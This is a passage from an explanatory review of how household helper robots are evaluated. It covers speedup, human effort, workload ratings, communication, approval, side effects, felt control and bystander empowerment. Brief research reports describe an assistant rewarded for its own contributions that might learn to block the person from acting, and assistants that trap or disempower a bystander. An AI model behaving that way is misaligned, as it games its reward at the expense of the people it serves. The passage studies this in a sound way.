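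Measuring the solo baseline differently could also change a speedup by a few hundredths or more, but it is unlikely to turn PARTNR's −0.29 into a gain.

The interface probably made all the helpers look more useful than they would be at home. Most people can pick up a fork faster by hand than with a mouse and a menu, so the interface slowed them but not the helper. In the formula above, if clumsy controls reduce Alice's speed by a quarter, the robot's speedup rises from 0.33 to 0.44, even though the robot is no faster.

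### From a simulated home to a real one

A physical robot also has to recognize objects and pick them up without dropping them. Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking away the simulated robot's advantages. With perfect vision and movement, two agents with separate planners succeeded in 73% of episodes and took an average of 3,295 steps. When the robot had to use learned movement skills, success fell to 57% and the average rose to 6,495 steps. When the agents also had to build their own picture of the home from camera images, success fell to 30% and the average rose to 12,491 steps.

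*COOPERA* (2025), which studies robots that adapt to a person's habits over several days, cites cost, safety risks and ethical problems as obstacles to multi-day trials in real homes. The study instead had six people work with a simulated robot. On the last day, the robot's success rate was between 35% and 49%, depending on the kind of help, which was close to its rate when it worked from real people's recorded behavior. These figures measure how often the robot managed to help, but they don't show how the six people would have done alone.

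## Did the person do less work?

Speedup measures how long a chore took, not how much of it Alice had to do. If she sits down while Bob sets the table, dinner may be later than if she had set it herself, but she has done hardly any of the work. Researchers have to measure her work separately from the time to find out how much of it Bob spared her.

### Faster is not always easier

Human effort is the work the person does during an episode. For the table for two, let each action Alice takes count as one unit of effort and each question she answers as three. Alone, she acts at every one of her 120 steps. With Bob, her time and effort can change in the same direction or in opposite ones:

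| What happens | Steps | Speedup | Alice's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice works alone | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Faster and easier: Bob brings the plates | 80 | +0.50 | 80 |
| Faster but harder: Bob brings the plates but stops to ask ten questions, which she answers as she works | 100 | +0.20 | 130 |
| Slower but easier: Bob brings everything except the forks, at half her pace, while she fetches the forks and sits down | 160 | −0.25 | 40 |
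| Slower and harder: Bob puts the plates in the dishwasher and she gets them back | 200 | −0.40 | 200 |

The Bob who asks ten questions gets a higher speedup score than the slow Bob who does most of the work, though many people would choose the slow one.

Watch-And-Help barely distinguishes these cases. Alice takes at most one action per step, so as long as she keeps busy, her step count and her action count are the same. The program that plays her also keeps working on whatever is left to do, whereas a real person might regularly sit down and let Bob finish.

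Whether a slower helper is worth having depends on how long the person would wait to avoid one action:

`actions saved × steps she would wait to avoid one > extra steps`

The slow Bob saves Alice 80 actions and adds 40 steps, so he is worth having if she would wait more than half a step to avoid each action. She might not be willing to wait that long if guests were at the door. If her knees hurt and she would wait five steps per action avoided, he would be worth having even if the chore took just under 520 steps. A benchmark with a limit of 250 steps would record that chore as a failure.

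For someone with limited mobility, actions also differ in difficulty. A wheelchair user may find reaching a high shelf once harder than crossing 30 meters of level floor. A helper that does only the reaching would lower her action count by just one, even if that was the action she dreaded.

### When offloading overstates the relief

Besides counting actions, researchers can measure how far the person walks and count the messages she sends or answers and her corrections (the times she undoes something the helper did). Each of these measures misses some of the work. For example, distance leaves out lifting, and a message count treats a reply that takes a second the same as one that takes a minute of thought.

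Task offloading, the share of completed sub-tasks that the helper did, is easier to calculate because it needs no record of the person's effort. But it says nothing about the work of supervising. Imagine that Bob delivers three of the six objects, so offloading is 50%. Alice spends 60 actions on the other three. For each of Bob's deliveries, she also spends six actions telling him what to fetch and eight walking over to check it:

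`60 + 3 × (6 + 8) = 102 actions`

Bob did half the sub-tasks but reduced her work by only 15%. In PARTNR, robots controlled by language models did 16% to 26% of the sub-tasks, yet the people they helped finished later than they would have alone.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the share of a person's attention spent instructing a robot its "attention demand". They measure a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is how long it can work without that person's attention. If Alice spends 5 seconds instructing Bob and he then works alone for 15 seconds, he takes up a quarter of her attention. Giving him a 5-second instruction saves her time on an errand that would take her 13 seconds, but not on one that would take her 4 seconds.

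Training a helper to maximize offloading is also risky. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own contributions to a shared building task, and warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. Alice would then do less work, but only because Bob was preventing her from doing it.

### Counting actions in a building game

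Laidlaw and colleagues measured effort directly in their Minecraft-like game. Sixteen people each built one house five times. They saw the goal as a transparent overlay that their assistants could not see. After a practice attempt, they built the house once alone and once with each of three assistants. The researchers varied the order of these four attempts to balance the effects of learning.

One assistant was a human expert. Another was a neural network trained first to predict simulated builders' actions and then to imitate recordings of a human helper. The third used AssistanceZero, the researchers' method, which predicts the person's goal and next actions and searches through possible plans. The researchers counted the blocks each participant placed or broke and divided that count by the number the same participant needed when working alone.

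People needed significantly fewer of these actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a chart, but they give exact figures for a simulated person:

| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | None |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
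| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 27% fewer actions, almost exactly the share of the house that the assistant built. That share was an accurate guide to the work saved here, probably because the person had few mistakes to correct. It was less accurate in an earlier set of tests with a different simulated person. One discarded assistant had a contribution of −14% because it did more damage than building. With that assistant, the person took 206 actions, compared with 200 alone, and completed less of the house.

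The participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest itself. Those corrections would be counted as one or two faults, even though each one saved the person from having to break several more blocks.

Counting blocks also allows a fairer comparison with working alone than measuring time does. Someone who builds the same house five times gets faster, but the house needs the same number of blocks each time, so practice can lower her count only by reducing her mistakes. But the count leaves out walking, waiting and looking, so circling the house to inspect every wall the assistant built would add nothing to a participant's count.

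### Did the help go where it was needed?

A helper can reduce the person's work by doing things she could easily have done, while leaving the one thing she can't do. Cao and colleagues designed two of Smart Help's measures to detect this. Their simulated person has limits on how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open, close or switch things on and off. Help is necessary when a goal is beyond her abilities:

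`helping necessity = necessary goals the helper met / all goals the helper met`

`helping rate = times the helper helped when needed / times help was needed`

Say the wine glasses are on a shelf that Alice can't reach. If Bob brings both glasses and both forks, his helping necessity is 50%, because she could have fetched the forks herself, and his helping rate is 100%. If he brings only one glass, his helping necessity is 100% and his helping rate is 50%. The two measures are useful only together, because a helper can raise its helping necessity by doing very little, or its helping rate by doing everything.

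Cao and colleagues give their helper 20 points for each goal it completes but subtract 30 if the person could have managed alone, because they think too much help can hurt people's self-esteem and deprive them of practice. In one example, the person carries a potato to the microwave but can't open the door. The helper trained without the penalty opens it and later also switches the microwave off, while the one trained with the penalty only opens the door.

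| Helper | Success rate | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows the true goal | 59.3% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| Trained without the penalty | 48.8% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| Penalty added late in training | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.1% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% |

Penalizing unnecessary help from the start was a mistake, because the helper had not yet learned how to help. Adding the penalty late raised helping necessity by about four points with almost no change in success. That gain is uncertain, because if the test covered all 420 combinations of room, task, ability and repetition, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.5 points.

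The published formula for helping necessity also doesn't match the results. It counts every unfinished task as zero, so the average helping necessity can't exceed the success rate, but it does in four of the five rows. The researchers may have credited necessary help in unfinished tasks too.

A larger problem is that these measures treat help as necessary only when the person can't finish the task alone. Someone with arthritis may be able to fetch all six objects one at a time but still want Bob to bring four of them to spare her pain. Smart Help would count his help as unnecessary and penalize him for it. Cao and colleagues also excluded every case where the person could finish without help, so they didn't measure whether the helper would leave a fully capable person alone. No real people took part, so the penalty is based on a theory about how people feel when they are helped rather than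 on measurements.

### Resting or waiting?

Researchers who study robots in shared workspaces often measure how well two partners' actions fit together, which they call fluency. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, retested four measures from Hoffman's 2019 work on the subject. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses all four as shares of the total task time. For an 80-step chore in which Alice is active for 60 steps, Bob for 50 and both at once for 40, they come out as follows:

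| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | Alice is doing nothing | 20/80 = 25% |
| Robot idle time | Bob is doing nothing | 30/80 = 38% |
| Concurrent activity | Both are active | 40/80 = 50% |
| Functional delay | Gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's | 4/80 = 5%, if Bob once starts four steps after Alice finishes |

Functional delay is negative when a robot anticipates its partner and starts moving before she is done, as *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out. If Bob set off for the next plate four steps before Alice put hers down, the delay would be −5%.

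Human idle time seems the closest of the four to a measure of relief, but it doesn't distinguish rest from waiting. The slow Bob leaves Alice idle for 120 of 160 steps, or 75% of the chore. She could spend those steps reading on the sofa, or standing at the table with a fork in her hand because he is blocking the cabinet.

Hoffman showed people simulations of a human and a robot working together. Weiss and colleagues report that his viewers found the team more fluent when the human was idle for longer and when functional delay was shorter. Hoffman suggested that the viewers might have seen the idle time as a welcome chance to rest. Weiss and colleagues then showed videos of a real person working with a robot arm called Sawyer to groups of about 50 people. In one set of videos, the person was idle for 86%, 83% or 73% of the task. For seven of eight statements about the team, the viewers' answers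 gave evidence against any difference between these videos. On the eighth, they thought the human more important when she was busier.

The clearest result came from comparing two videos. Both partners were active at once for 28% of the time in the first and 49% in the second. Viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together in the second video, and the data were 33 times as likely if the ratings really differed between the videos as if they did not. The time when both partners were idle was also shorter in the second video, so either change could explain the result.

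These findings concern how teamwork looks to outside observers, who may admire a person and a robot for never stopping even when the person would rather sit down.

### How demanding did it feel?

Workload is how demanding the person felt the task was. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. In the full version, she also compares the scales in 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average of the ratings.

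Here are ratings that Alice might give after working alone and after working with a Bob who does the carrying but needs constant instructions:

| Scale | What it asks about | Alone | With Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding and remembering | 20 | 60 |
| Physical demand | Lifting, walking and reaching | 70 | 20 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 30 | 30 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did, where 0 is perfect | 20 | 30 |
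| Effort | How hard she had to work | 60 | 40 |
| Frustration | Irritation and stress | 20 | 40 |
| Plain average | | 37 | 37 |

The average shows no difference with Bob's help, though he changed the work completely. Depending on how Alice weights the ratings, her score can fall or rise. If she has bad knees and gives physical demand a weight of 5, effort 4, frustration 3, temporal demand 2, mental demand 1 and performance 0, her score falls from 49 alone to 33 with Bob. If she instead finds giving instructions exhausting and weights mental demand most and physical demand least, her score could nearly double with Bob. Researchers should therefore report the six ratings as well as the total.

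The questionnaire has other weaknesses. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so people who expect a high number to mean success can answer it backwards. Mental demand and effort overlap, and respondents may separate them differently. People answer from memory, so an annoying last minute can affect how they rate the whole chore. One person's 40 may be another's 60, so it is most informative to compare the same person's ratings with and without the helper.

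Asking people whether the helper was useful can't replace these ratings. In the Watch-And-Help trial, for example, participants rated Bob but not how demanding their own work was. Someone could find him very helpful and still find it tiring to tell him what to do.

### A helper that talks too much

Messages can save work or create it. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, developed an assistant for simulated homes that decides when to speak by estimating how much a message would change the person's plan:

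`value of a message = expected change in the person's plan − cost of the message`

Staying silent has a value of zero, so the assistant speaks only when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for speaking. If it sees the person open the fridge to look for plates, for example, it tells her they are on the coffee table. It wouldn't mention an object she doesn't need.

Twelve people did household tasks in the simulator, once alone and once with each of four assistants. One assistant used GOMA, one never spoke, one told participants about random objects whose locations they didn't know, and the fourth was CoELA, which is built on a language model. After each trial with an assistant, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7: it was helpful, it understood their goal, its communication was useful, and it communicated more than necessary.

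GOMA had the largest speedup and the best ratings, which Ying and colleagues published as charts. Participants complained that the assistant that sent random messages talked more than necessary. This assistant had done slightly better than the silent one in tests with a simulated person, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. It did no better with real people, who stopped paying attention to it and missed the useful messages. Tests with a simulated person who reads everything can't reveal this problem.

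In tests on a cooking game with a simulated person, Ying and colleagues also added up steps, messages and a penalty for food that had gone cold. The total was 58 with GOMA, 65 with a silent assistant, and 72 with one that reported every completed sub-task and regularly asked about the person's progress. Counting a message as one step is arbitrary, though, because an interruption may burden someone concentrating on a hot pan far more than an extra step would.

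### Does help feel as useful as it is?

In the Minecraft study, people's impressions largely matched the counts. They rated the imitation-trained assistant, which had saved a simulated person only four actions, 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0.

Participants' impressions were less reliable about how well the helper understood their goal. GOMA and CoELA inferred the person's goal with the same method, but participants thought only GOMA understood it. Ying and colleagues explain that GOMA's messages were about things the person needed, while CoELA reported progress on its own part of the task. A high rating for understanding may therefore reflect what a helper talks about more than what it has inferred.

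People can also misjudge how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers AI software rather than a physical helper. The 16 developers in the study thought AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. A follow-up by the same research organization, METR (2026), estimated that newer tools cut the time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

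People can also underestimate how much time a helper saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which people finished a short, well-defined task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. Someone with a robot at home would have even less basis for an estimate than these programmers, because she would rarely do the same chore without the robot under the same conditions.

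## Would the person have approved of how the task was done?

Suppose two versions of Bob each help Alice set the table in 80 steps. One brings two plates from the nearest cabinet. The other searches the drawers in her bedroom, leaves them open, and brings the wine glasses, which she wanted to choose herself. Both earn a success, a speedup of 0.50 and a cumulative reward of 0.68, because the scores depend only on whether the table is set and how long that took.

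Alice would probably endorse only the first version's work. Endorsement is her informed approval of how a task was done, which is separate from approving the end state. To endorse the work, she has to know what Bob did, including in rooms she never entered.

### Valuing the whole course of events

An episode is a sequence of states and actions:

`ξ = s₀, a₀, b₀, s₁, a₁, b₁, …, s_T`

Here s is the state of the home, a is Alice's action, b is Bob's action and T is the last step. The benchmark's scores use very little of this sequence:

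`score = f(g(s_T), T)`

The function g equals 1 if the final state meets every goal predicate and 0 if it doesn't. Speedup also uses Alice's solo time, which is the same for both Bobs. The open drawers are part of the final state, but no goal predicate covers them. Bob's search of the bedroom happened in the middle of the sequence, so it affects the score only through the time it took. Alice's valuation, U(ξ), can depend on any part of the sequence.

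Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, compare the whole sequence with the one that would have unfolded without the robot:

`benefit of the robot = ΔV − ΔC`

ΔV is the change in the value of the goals the person achieves, and ΔC is the change in the cost of the actions. That cost can include effort and how much the person enjoys the action. Suppose fetching the plates costs Alice 10 points and choosing the glasses costs her −5, because she likes doing it. If Bob fetches only the plates, he lowers her cost by 10 points, but if he also brings the glasses, he lowers it by only 5.

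Even this formula can leave out something she minds. It assigns value only to completed goals, so if Bob opens a drawer to read the labels on her medicine and then closes it, neither term changes unless researchers count privacy as a goal.

### A helper with no reason to put things back

A side effect is a change the helper makes to the home that the goal did not require. The clearest measurement comes from the online version of Watch-And-Help, where the helper has to guess the goal and may pick up a third fork when the person wants only two. Puig and colleagues' helper, NOPA, could return such objects to where it found them. When they removed its reason for doing so, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, but its speedup fell only marginally, so a developer looking only at speedup would hardly have noticed the difference.

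This happened because the helper's formula for choosing errands subtracts 5 points for each extra change to the home. The helper counts changes from the home's starting state, so an errand that reverses a change gains 5 points.

Suppose Bob is holding a spare fork that he took from a counter two meters away. He needs two steps to walk back and one to put it down. Returning it saves Alice no time, but if the fork counts as one change, the value of returning it is −3 + 5, or +2, so he makes the trip. Without the penalty, the value is −3, and he never returns anything because every return trip has a negative value. Even with the penalty, he wouldn't return the fork to a counter eight meters away, because that takes nine steps and has a value of −4.

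The 11.2% is relative, and Puig and colleagues don't give the underlying number of changes. It could mean 11 unnecessary changes instead of 10, or 111 instead of 100. They also didn't ask anyone whether the difference mattered.

Distance from the starting state is also a crude substitute for what Alice wants. If every change counts equally, moving her reading glasses is no worse than moving a fork. Bob can search every drawer without a penalty as long as he closes them. If the living room was a mess when the episode began, the formula rewards him for restoring the mess. The formula also doesn't distinguish his changes from hers, although Puig and colleagues describe the helper as returning objects it picked up itself.

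### Faster, but less in control

A helper can leave the home exactly as Alice wants it and still annoy her by taking over. Researchers have studied this most directly in shared control, where a person steers a robot while software assists.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), ten people used joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With one method, the robot helped only once it had predicted with enough confidence which object the person wanted. With the other, it helped from the start by moving towards all the likely objects at once. People finished sooner with the second method, moved the joysticks less and recognized that it was quicker. But they felt less in control (p = 0.007), and one participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 for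 the slower method to 7 for the faster one, their average preference was 2.9. This lean towards the slower method was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people.

A second trial used a harder task, spearing bites of food with a fork held by the arm. Javdani and colleagues added two conditions, one with no assistance and one with full autonomy, and analyzed results from 22 people. People felt less in control with each increase in assistance. Between the two shared methods, they now preferred the one that helped more (p = 0.006). Full autonomy was the fastest of the four conditions. On average, people ranked it below steering the arm with no help, but this difference was not significant.

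Under full autonomy, the robot also chose which bite to take, which gave people a reason to dislike it besides the loss of control. The robot had the wrong goal for one participant, who complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the faster method for grasping. Several earlier studies of shared control and human-robot teams had found that people were more satisfied when tasks went faster, even if they gave up some control. In an earlier study where people preferred more control, the completion times were indistinguishable, so having more control didn't take longer. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) describes a similar case, in which continuous assistance with driving a telepresence robot performed about as well as a switch between manual and automatic driving. People who preferred the switch often said it gave them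 more control.

Task difficulty might explain why people wanted less help with grasping and more with feeding, but it can't explain the results that Kim, Hazlett and colleagues reported in 2010 in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Their participants were ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. Over three weeks, one group steered a robot arm directly, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and let the arm fetch it. The automatic mode was more efficient, but its users were no more satisfied. Each person used only one mode, so no participant could compare the two.

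Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues found something similar with a feeding robot in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020). Ten people with mobility impairments tried several versions. In the least autonomous one, the person decided how the robot picked up each piece of fruit, when it approached and how it offered the food. Each of the other versions made one of these decisions itself. Participants had no clear preference for the versions that decided more. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) suggests a possible reason: steering a robot by hand may help people whose disability limits what they can do regain some independence and competence, even if it takes more effort.

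Who sets up the robot may matter more than whether it acts by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate how much control they would feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. The coefficients of their statistical model imply these differences from a robot that the user steers:

| Robot | Who programs or operates it | Difference in felt control |
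|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | The user | 0 |
| Acts alone after learning from the user's demonstrations | The user | −0.87 |
| Acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | A third party | −1.88 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | A third party | −2.00 |

In riskier situations, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants more strongly preferred robots they controlled. All were under 35. They judged the robots from a video and short descriptions, so their views might change after a week with a real one.

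In the original Watch-And-Help, Bob learns only a list of objects and destinations from Alice's demonstration. The demonstration also shows which cabinet she tries first, what she closes behind her and what order she likes. Alice might find it easier to approve of a helper that learned these habits too, although they would not count toward its speedup, success rate or cumulative reward.

### Help that leaves the person undisturbed

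A helper might avoid the conflict over control by never interfering with what the person is doing. *Assistance Without Interruption*, whose measure of steps saved came up earlier, treats the person's plan as fixed and lets the robot only add actions that support it. For example, the robot can bring a knife to the counter while the person is still washing the tomato she is about to cut.

The benchmark describes each task in text, listing the person's actions and the things the robot could do. The robot has to choose an action and when to take it, or choose to do nothing. A language model wrote the 2,000 training episodes, and researchers checked them and marked the best help in each. About 75% of the episodes call for one act of help, 20% for two and 5% for none. The researchers then tested their own method and several versions of GPT-4 on seven new tasks.

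| Method | Steps saved | Task success | Choices that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Best GPT-4 version | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| The researchers' method | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |

The third measure, agreement with the experts, comes closest to judging how the robot helped. It can reveal differences that success rates miss. On the television-watching task, GPT-4 matched the experts only 32% of the time and the new method 73%, yet their success rates were 93% and 98%. But Alice may not approve of what an expert would endorse. The measure also counts a useful action as a mistake if it differs from the experts' choice.

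The benchmark can't show whether the robot's help interrupts the person, because the researchers ruled out interruptions in advance. The simulated person follows a script whatever the robot does, and the robot follows a protocol that keeps it from taking objects or space the person needs. A real person might stop working to see what was moving behind her, even if the robot never touched her things. In two demonstrations, a physical robot brought a garbage can to someone peeling an apple and helped someone clear a table, but the researchers report no ratings from either person.

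People sometimes want a helper to interrupt them. If Alice is about to put salt in the sugar bowl, she would probably want the robot to point out the mistake, but a robot that treats her plan as fixed would help her make it by bringing the salt.

### A simulated person who can object

Patel and Chernova go further and let the simulated person respond to what the robot did. Their robot receives no instructions. It observes a household's routines and moves objects it predicts someone will need, such as a cereal bowl before breakfast. The routines come from a dataset covering several weeks in three simulated households.

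When the robot moves something unexpectedly, the language model GPT-4o-mini determines how the person responds. She can leave the object there, put it back, or take it to where she will need it next. In a second version, the person follows a script. When she needs an object, she collects it from wherever the robot left it, but she never puts anything back.

The researchers count the moves the robot saved her, subtract those she made to put things back, and divide by the number she would have made alone. They separately report how often she had to fetch an object from an unexpected place.

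| Helper | Net moves saved, scripted person | Net moves saved, person who can object | Moves made from an unexpected place, person who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | +16.6% | +2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | +20.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly | +19.5% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP, the researchers' method | +30.8% | +17.7% | 11.7% |
| Robot that knows the person's future moves | +51.3% | +44.4% | 8.2% |

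STREAK, an earlier method, saves the scripted person a fifth of her moves. When the person can put things back, it raises her moves to about 260 for every 100 she would have made alone. Its errors compound because each unwanted move and each correction changes both the home and the data it retrains on every five days. When the researchers scored STREAK only against recordings of people living without a robot, it looked better than SLaTe-PRO.

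GAP does better partly because it learns from objections. It estimates how often the person builds on each kind of placement instead of undoing it, and it briefly avoids repeating a move they have just rejected. The 11.7% in the last column may overstate its mistakes, since even a robot that knew the future scored 8.2%.

In this simulation, a person who accepts a move doesn't necessarily approve of it. The researchers tell the language model to minimize the person's effort and to undo a move mainly when leaving the object would do harm, such as letting food spoil. If the robot puts the person's laptop on the sofa and she won't need it soon, she may leave it there because moving it isn't worth the walk. The model is also told about each unexpected move as soon as it happens, whereas a real person might find the laptop hours later.

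The simulation doesn't measure whether the simulated person would rather have done something herself. If the robot makes the move she was about to make, it counts as a move saved. The routines include getting out a chessboard, a book and a guitar, and the robot gets as much credit for laying these out as for putting away the dishes. The formula for the robot's benefit can account for enjoyment, but in their experiments Patel and Chernova give almost every action the same cost. They also say that their simulated person should be checked in studies with real users.

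### How could researchers measure approval?

Researchers could ask Alice to rate how Bob worked, count what she undoes, have her choose between recordings of two helpers, or see whether she asks for his help again. Each measure can go wrong if she doesn't know what he did, wants to be polite, or judges his methods by how the table looks.

| Measure | Alice misses a hidden change | Alice is being polite | Alice judges by the result |
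|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chore | Too favorable | Too favorable | A complete table raises it, and a missing fork lowers it |
| Undo and correction rate | Counts the change as accepted | She may leave things alone while researchers watch | Fairly robust, because she responds to each change |
| Choice between recordings | Can reveal the change, if a camera caught it | Fairly robust, if she can't tell which helper the researchers favor | Fairly robust, if both recordings end the same way |
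| Using the helper again | No effect until she finds out | Fairly robust, if she decides at home | May continue because the results are good |

These are mostly predictions, but the feeding trial offers some evidence about how people judge a robot by its results. The fully autonomous robot missed a bite for eight people, and five of them blamed the algorithm in their comments. Nineteen people missed at least once while steering without help, but only two of them commented on their own performance. *Cyber Human Interaction* describes the same asymmetry in satisfaction. Users' satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they controlled the robot manually, but it dropped sharply when an autonomous robot made errors. A low rating may therefore reflect one visible mistake more than how the robot usually does the task.

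Undo rates have the advantage that nobody has to fill in a questionnaire, but they can greatly understate disapproval. Suppose Bob makes ten changes that the goal didn't require, and Alice would object to six of them if she knew about them all. She notices three of the six and thinks only one is worth the trouble of fixing:

`6/10 × 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/10`

The undo rate is 10%, although she disapproves of 60% of the changes. The rate can also overstate disapproval, because she might move a plate back after changing her mind about where to eat. And people may like a helper because it responds well to correction, as the building game showed.

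Researchers can use recordings to study how people judge the way a task was done, separately from its result. They could show Alice two episodes with the same final table and the same number of steps, one with the bedroom search and one without, and ask which she prefers. If 20 people made this choice and had no preference, there would be about a 4% chance that 15 or more would pick the same recording. But watching Bob squeeze past someone in a recording is different from experiencing it in person.

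People's willingness to use a helper again shows what they will accept, which depends on much besides how it does the task. Someone who can't eat without a robot might keep using one she finds overbearing. When asked in the grasping trial whether they would like to use each method, people rated the slower one 4.9 out of 7 and the faster one 4.1, but the difference was not significant. Approval can also change with familiarity. One participant disliked the faster method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

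Researchers could test how much hidden changes matter by asking Alice for the same rating twice, before and after showing her a list of everything Bob moved and every drawer he opened. The second rating would be closer to informed approval, and any drop would show how much the first depended on her not knowing about those actions.

### Whose approval counts?

A helper that pleases Alice may annoy her flatmate. Suppose Carol lives in the same apartment and is about to make lunch when Bob takes the last two clean plates to set Alice's table. Alice's speedup goes up, but Carol has to wash a plate. Watch-And-Help can't account for Carol's inconvenience because Alice is the only person living in the home.

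In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how an assistant affects a bystander's control over her surroundings. They call this control "empowerment" and define it as the mutual information between a person's actions and the state that follows, or how much her actions reveal about what will happen. If Carol is equally likely to step in any of four directions and all are free, her choice determines which of four places she ends up in, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If Bob blocks two directions, two of her choices leave her where she was, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. If he blocks all four, it falls to zero.

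The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where a user and a bystander walked towards changing goals, and boxes could block their way. The assistant had learned to help only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring and pursuing the user's goal. Throughout each episode, the researchers measured the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

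| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two rows are the closest to a household robot, but they are weak evidence of harm. If the researchers counted any decrease, as their definition suggests, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would also score around 50%. The comparison with random actions also doesn't show how the bystander would have fared without an assistant. The 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. A household robot can't freeze anyone, but it could have a similar effect by holding on to the only corkscrew.

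Some individual cases are more informative than the averages. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because freeing her would never have helped the user. A penalty for changing the home, like NOPA's, would miss the second case because the assistant had left the box where it was.

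Yang, Cakmak and colleagues also trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one significantly raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Alice would have to accept slower help from Bob for Carol's sake, and weighting the two people's empowerment equally is only one way to decide how much slower.

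Someone still has to choose the weights. Patel and Chernova point out that family members, caregivers and doctors may all want a say in the values a home robot follows, and that a caregiver might want it to do less so that the person stays independent. They call settling such conflicts "a genuine ethical problem". Counting approvals wouldn't settle them, since Carol may care far more about her lunch than Alice does about saving a few steps. Neither should be able to override the other's right to keep a drawer closed by voting against it.

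## Should a helper be judged by one score or several?

A developer choosing which of ten versions of Bob to keep can rank them by speedup alone. Using several scores describes each version more fully, but then someone has to decide how much each score matters.

### The case for one number

Speedup is quick to measure. The Watch-And-Help simulator runs about ten actions a second. Even if Alice and Bob both used all 250 steps of all 500 test episodes, one copy of the simulator would finish in about seven hours, plus any planning time. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 42 minutes. A developer can therefore repeat the test after every code change, without recruiting anyone.

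It is also hard to dispute. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of research on human-machine teams, describes measures of the machine as largely objective and reproducible, while measures of the person rely heavily on subjective assessment. Two researchers can check whether the table task took 80 steps by running the episode again, but they may still disagree about whether Bob was considerate.

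A single score also leaves less room for picking a flattering result. If a developer compares two equally good helpers on seven unrelated scores, the chance that at least one score shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Seven scores may also fail to rank the helpers. If each score is equally likely to favor either helper, one helper will lead on all seven in only 1 of 64 comparisons on average. Real scores tend to move together, which usually makes both problems milder but doesn't eliminate them.

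In the Watch-And-Help trial, people's ratings of the helpers' knowledge, helpfulness and trustworthiness agreed with the objective scores. If that were true of helpers in general, developers would learn little from the added expense of asking people to rate them.

### How far does that agreement reach?

The trial compared only three helpers, which can be ranked in six ways, so a rating unrelated to performance would match the order of the scores one time in six. The helpers were also very different. One had a random goal, and people would have rated it low on almost any question.

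Agreement across such a wide range says little about helpers that are close together. Suppose people's ratings rise by 5 points for each unit of speedup, and everything else they care about moves the ratings up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If s is the standard deviation of the helpers' speedups, the correlation between rating and speedup is:

`5s / √((5s)² + 0.5²)`

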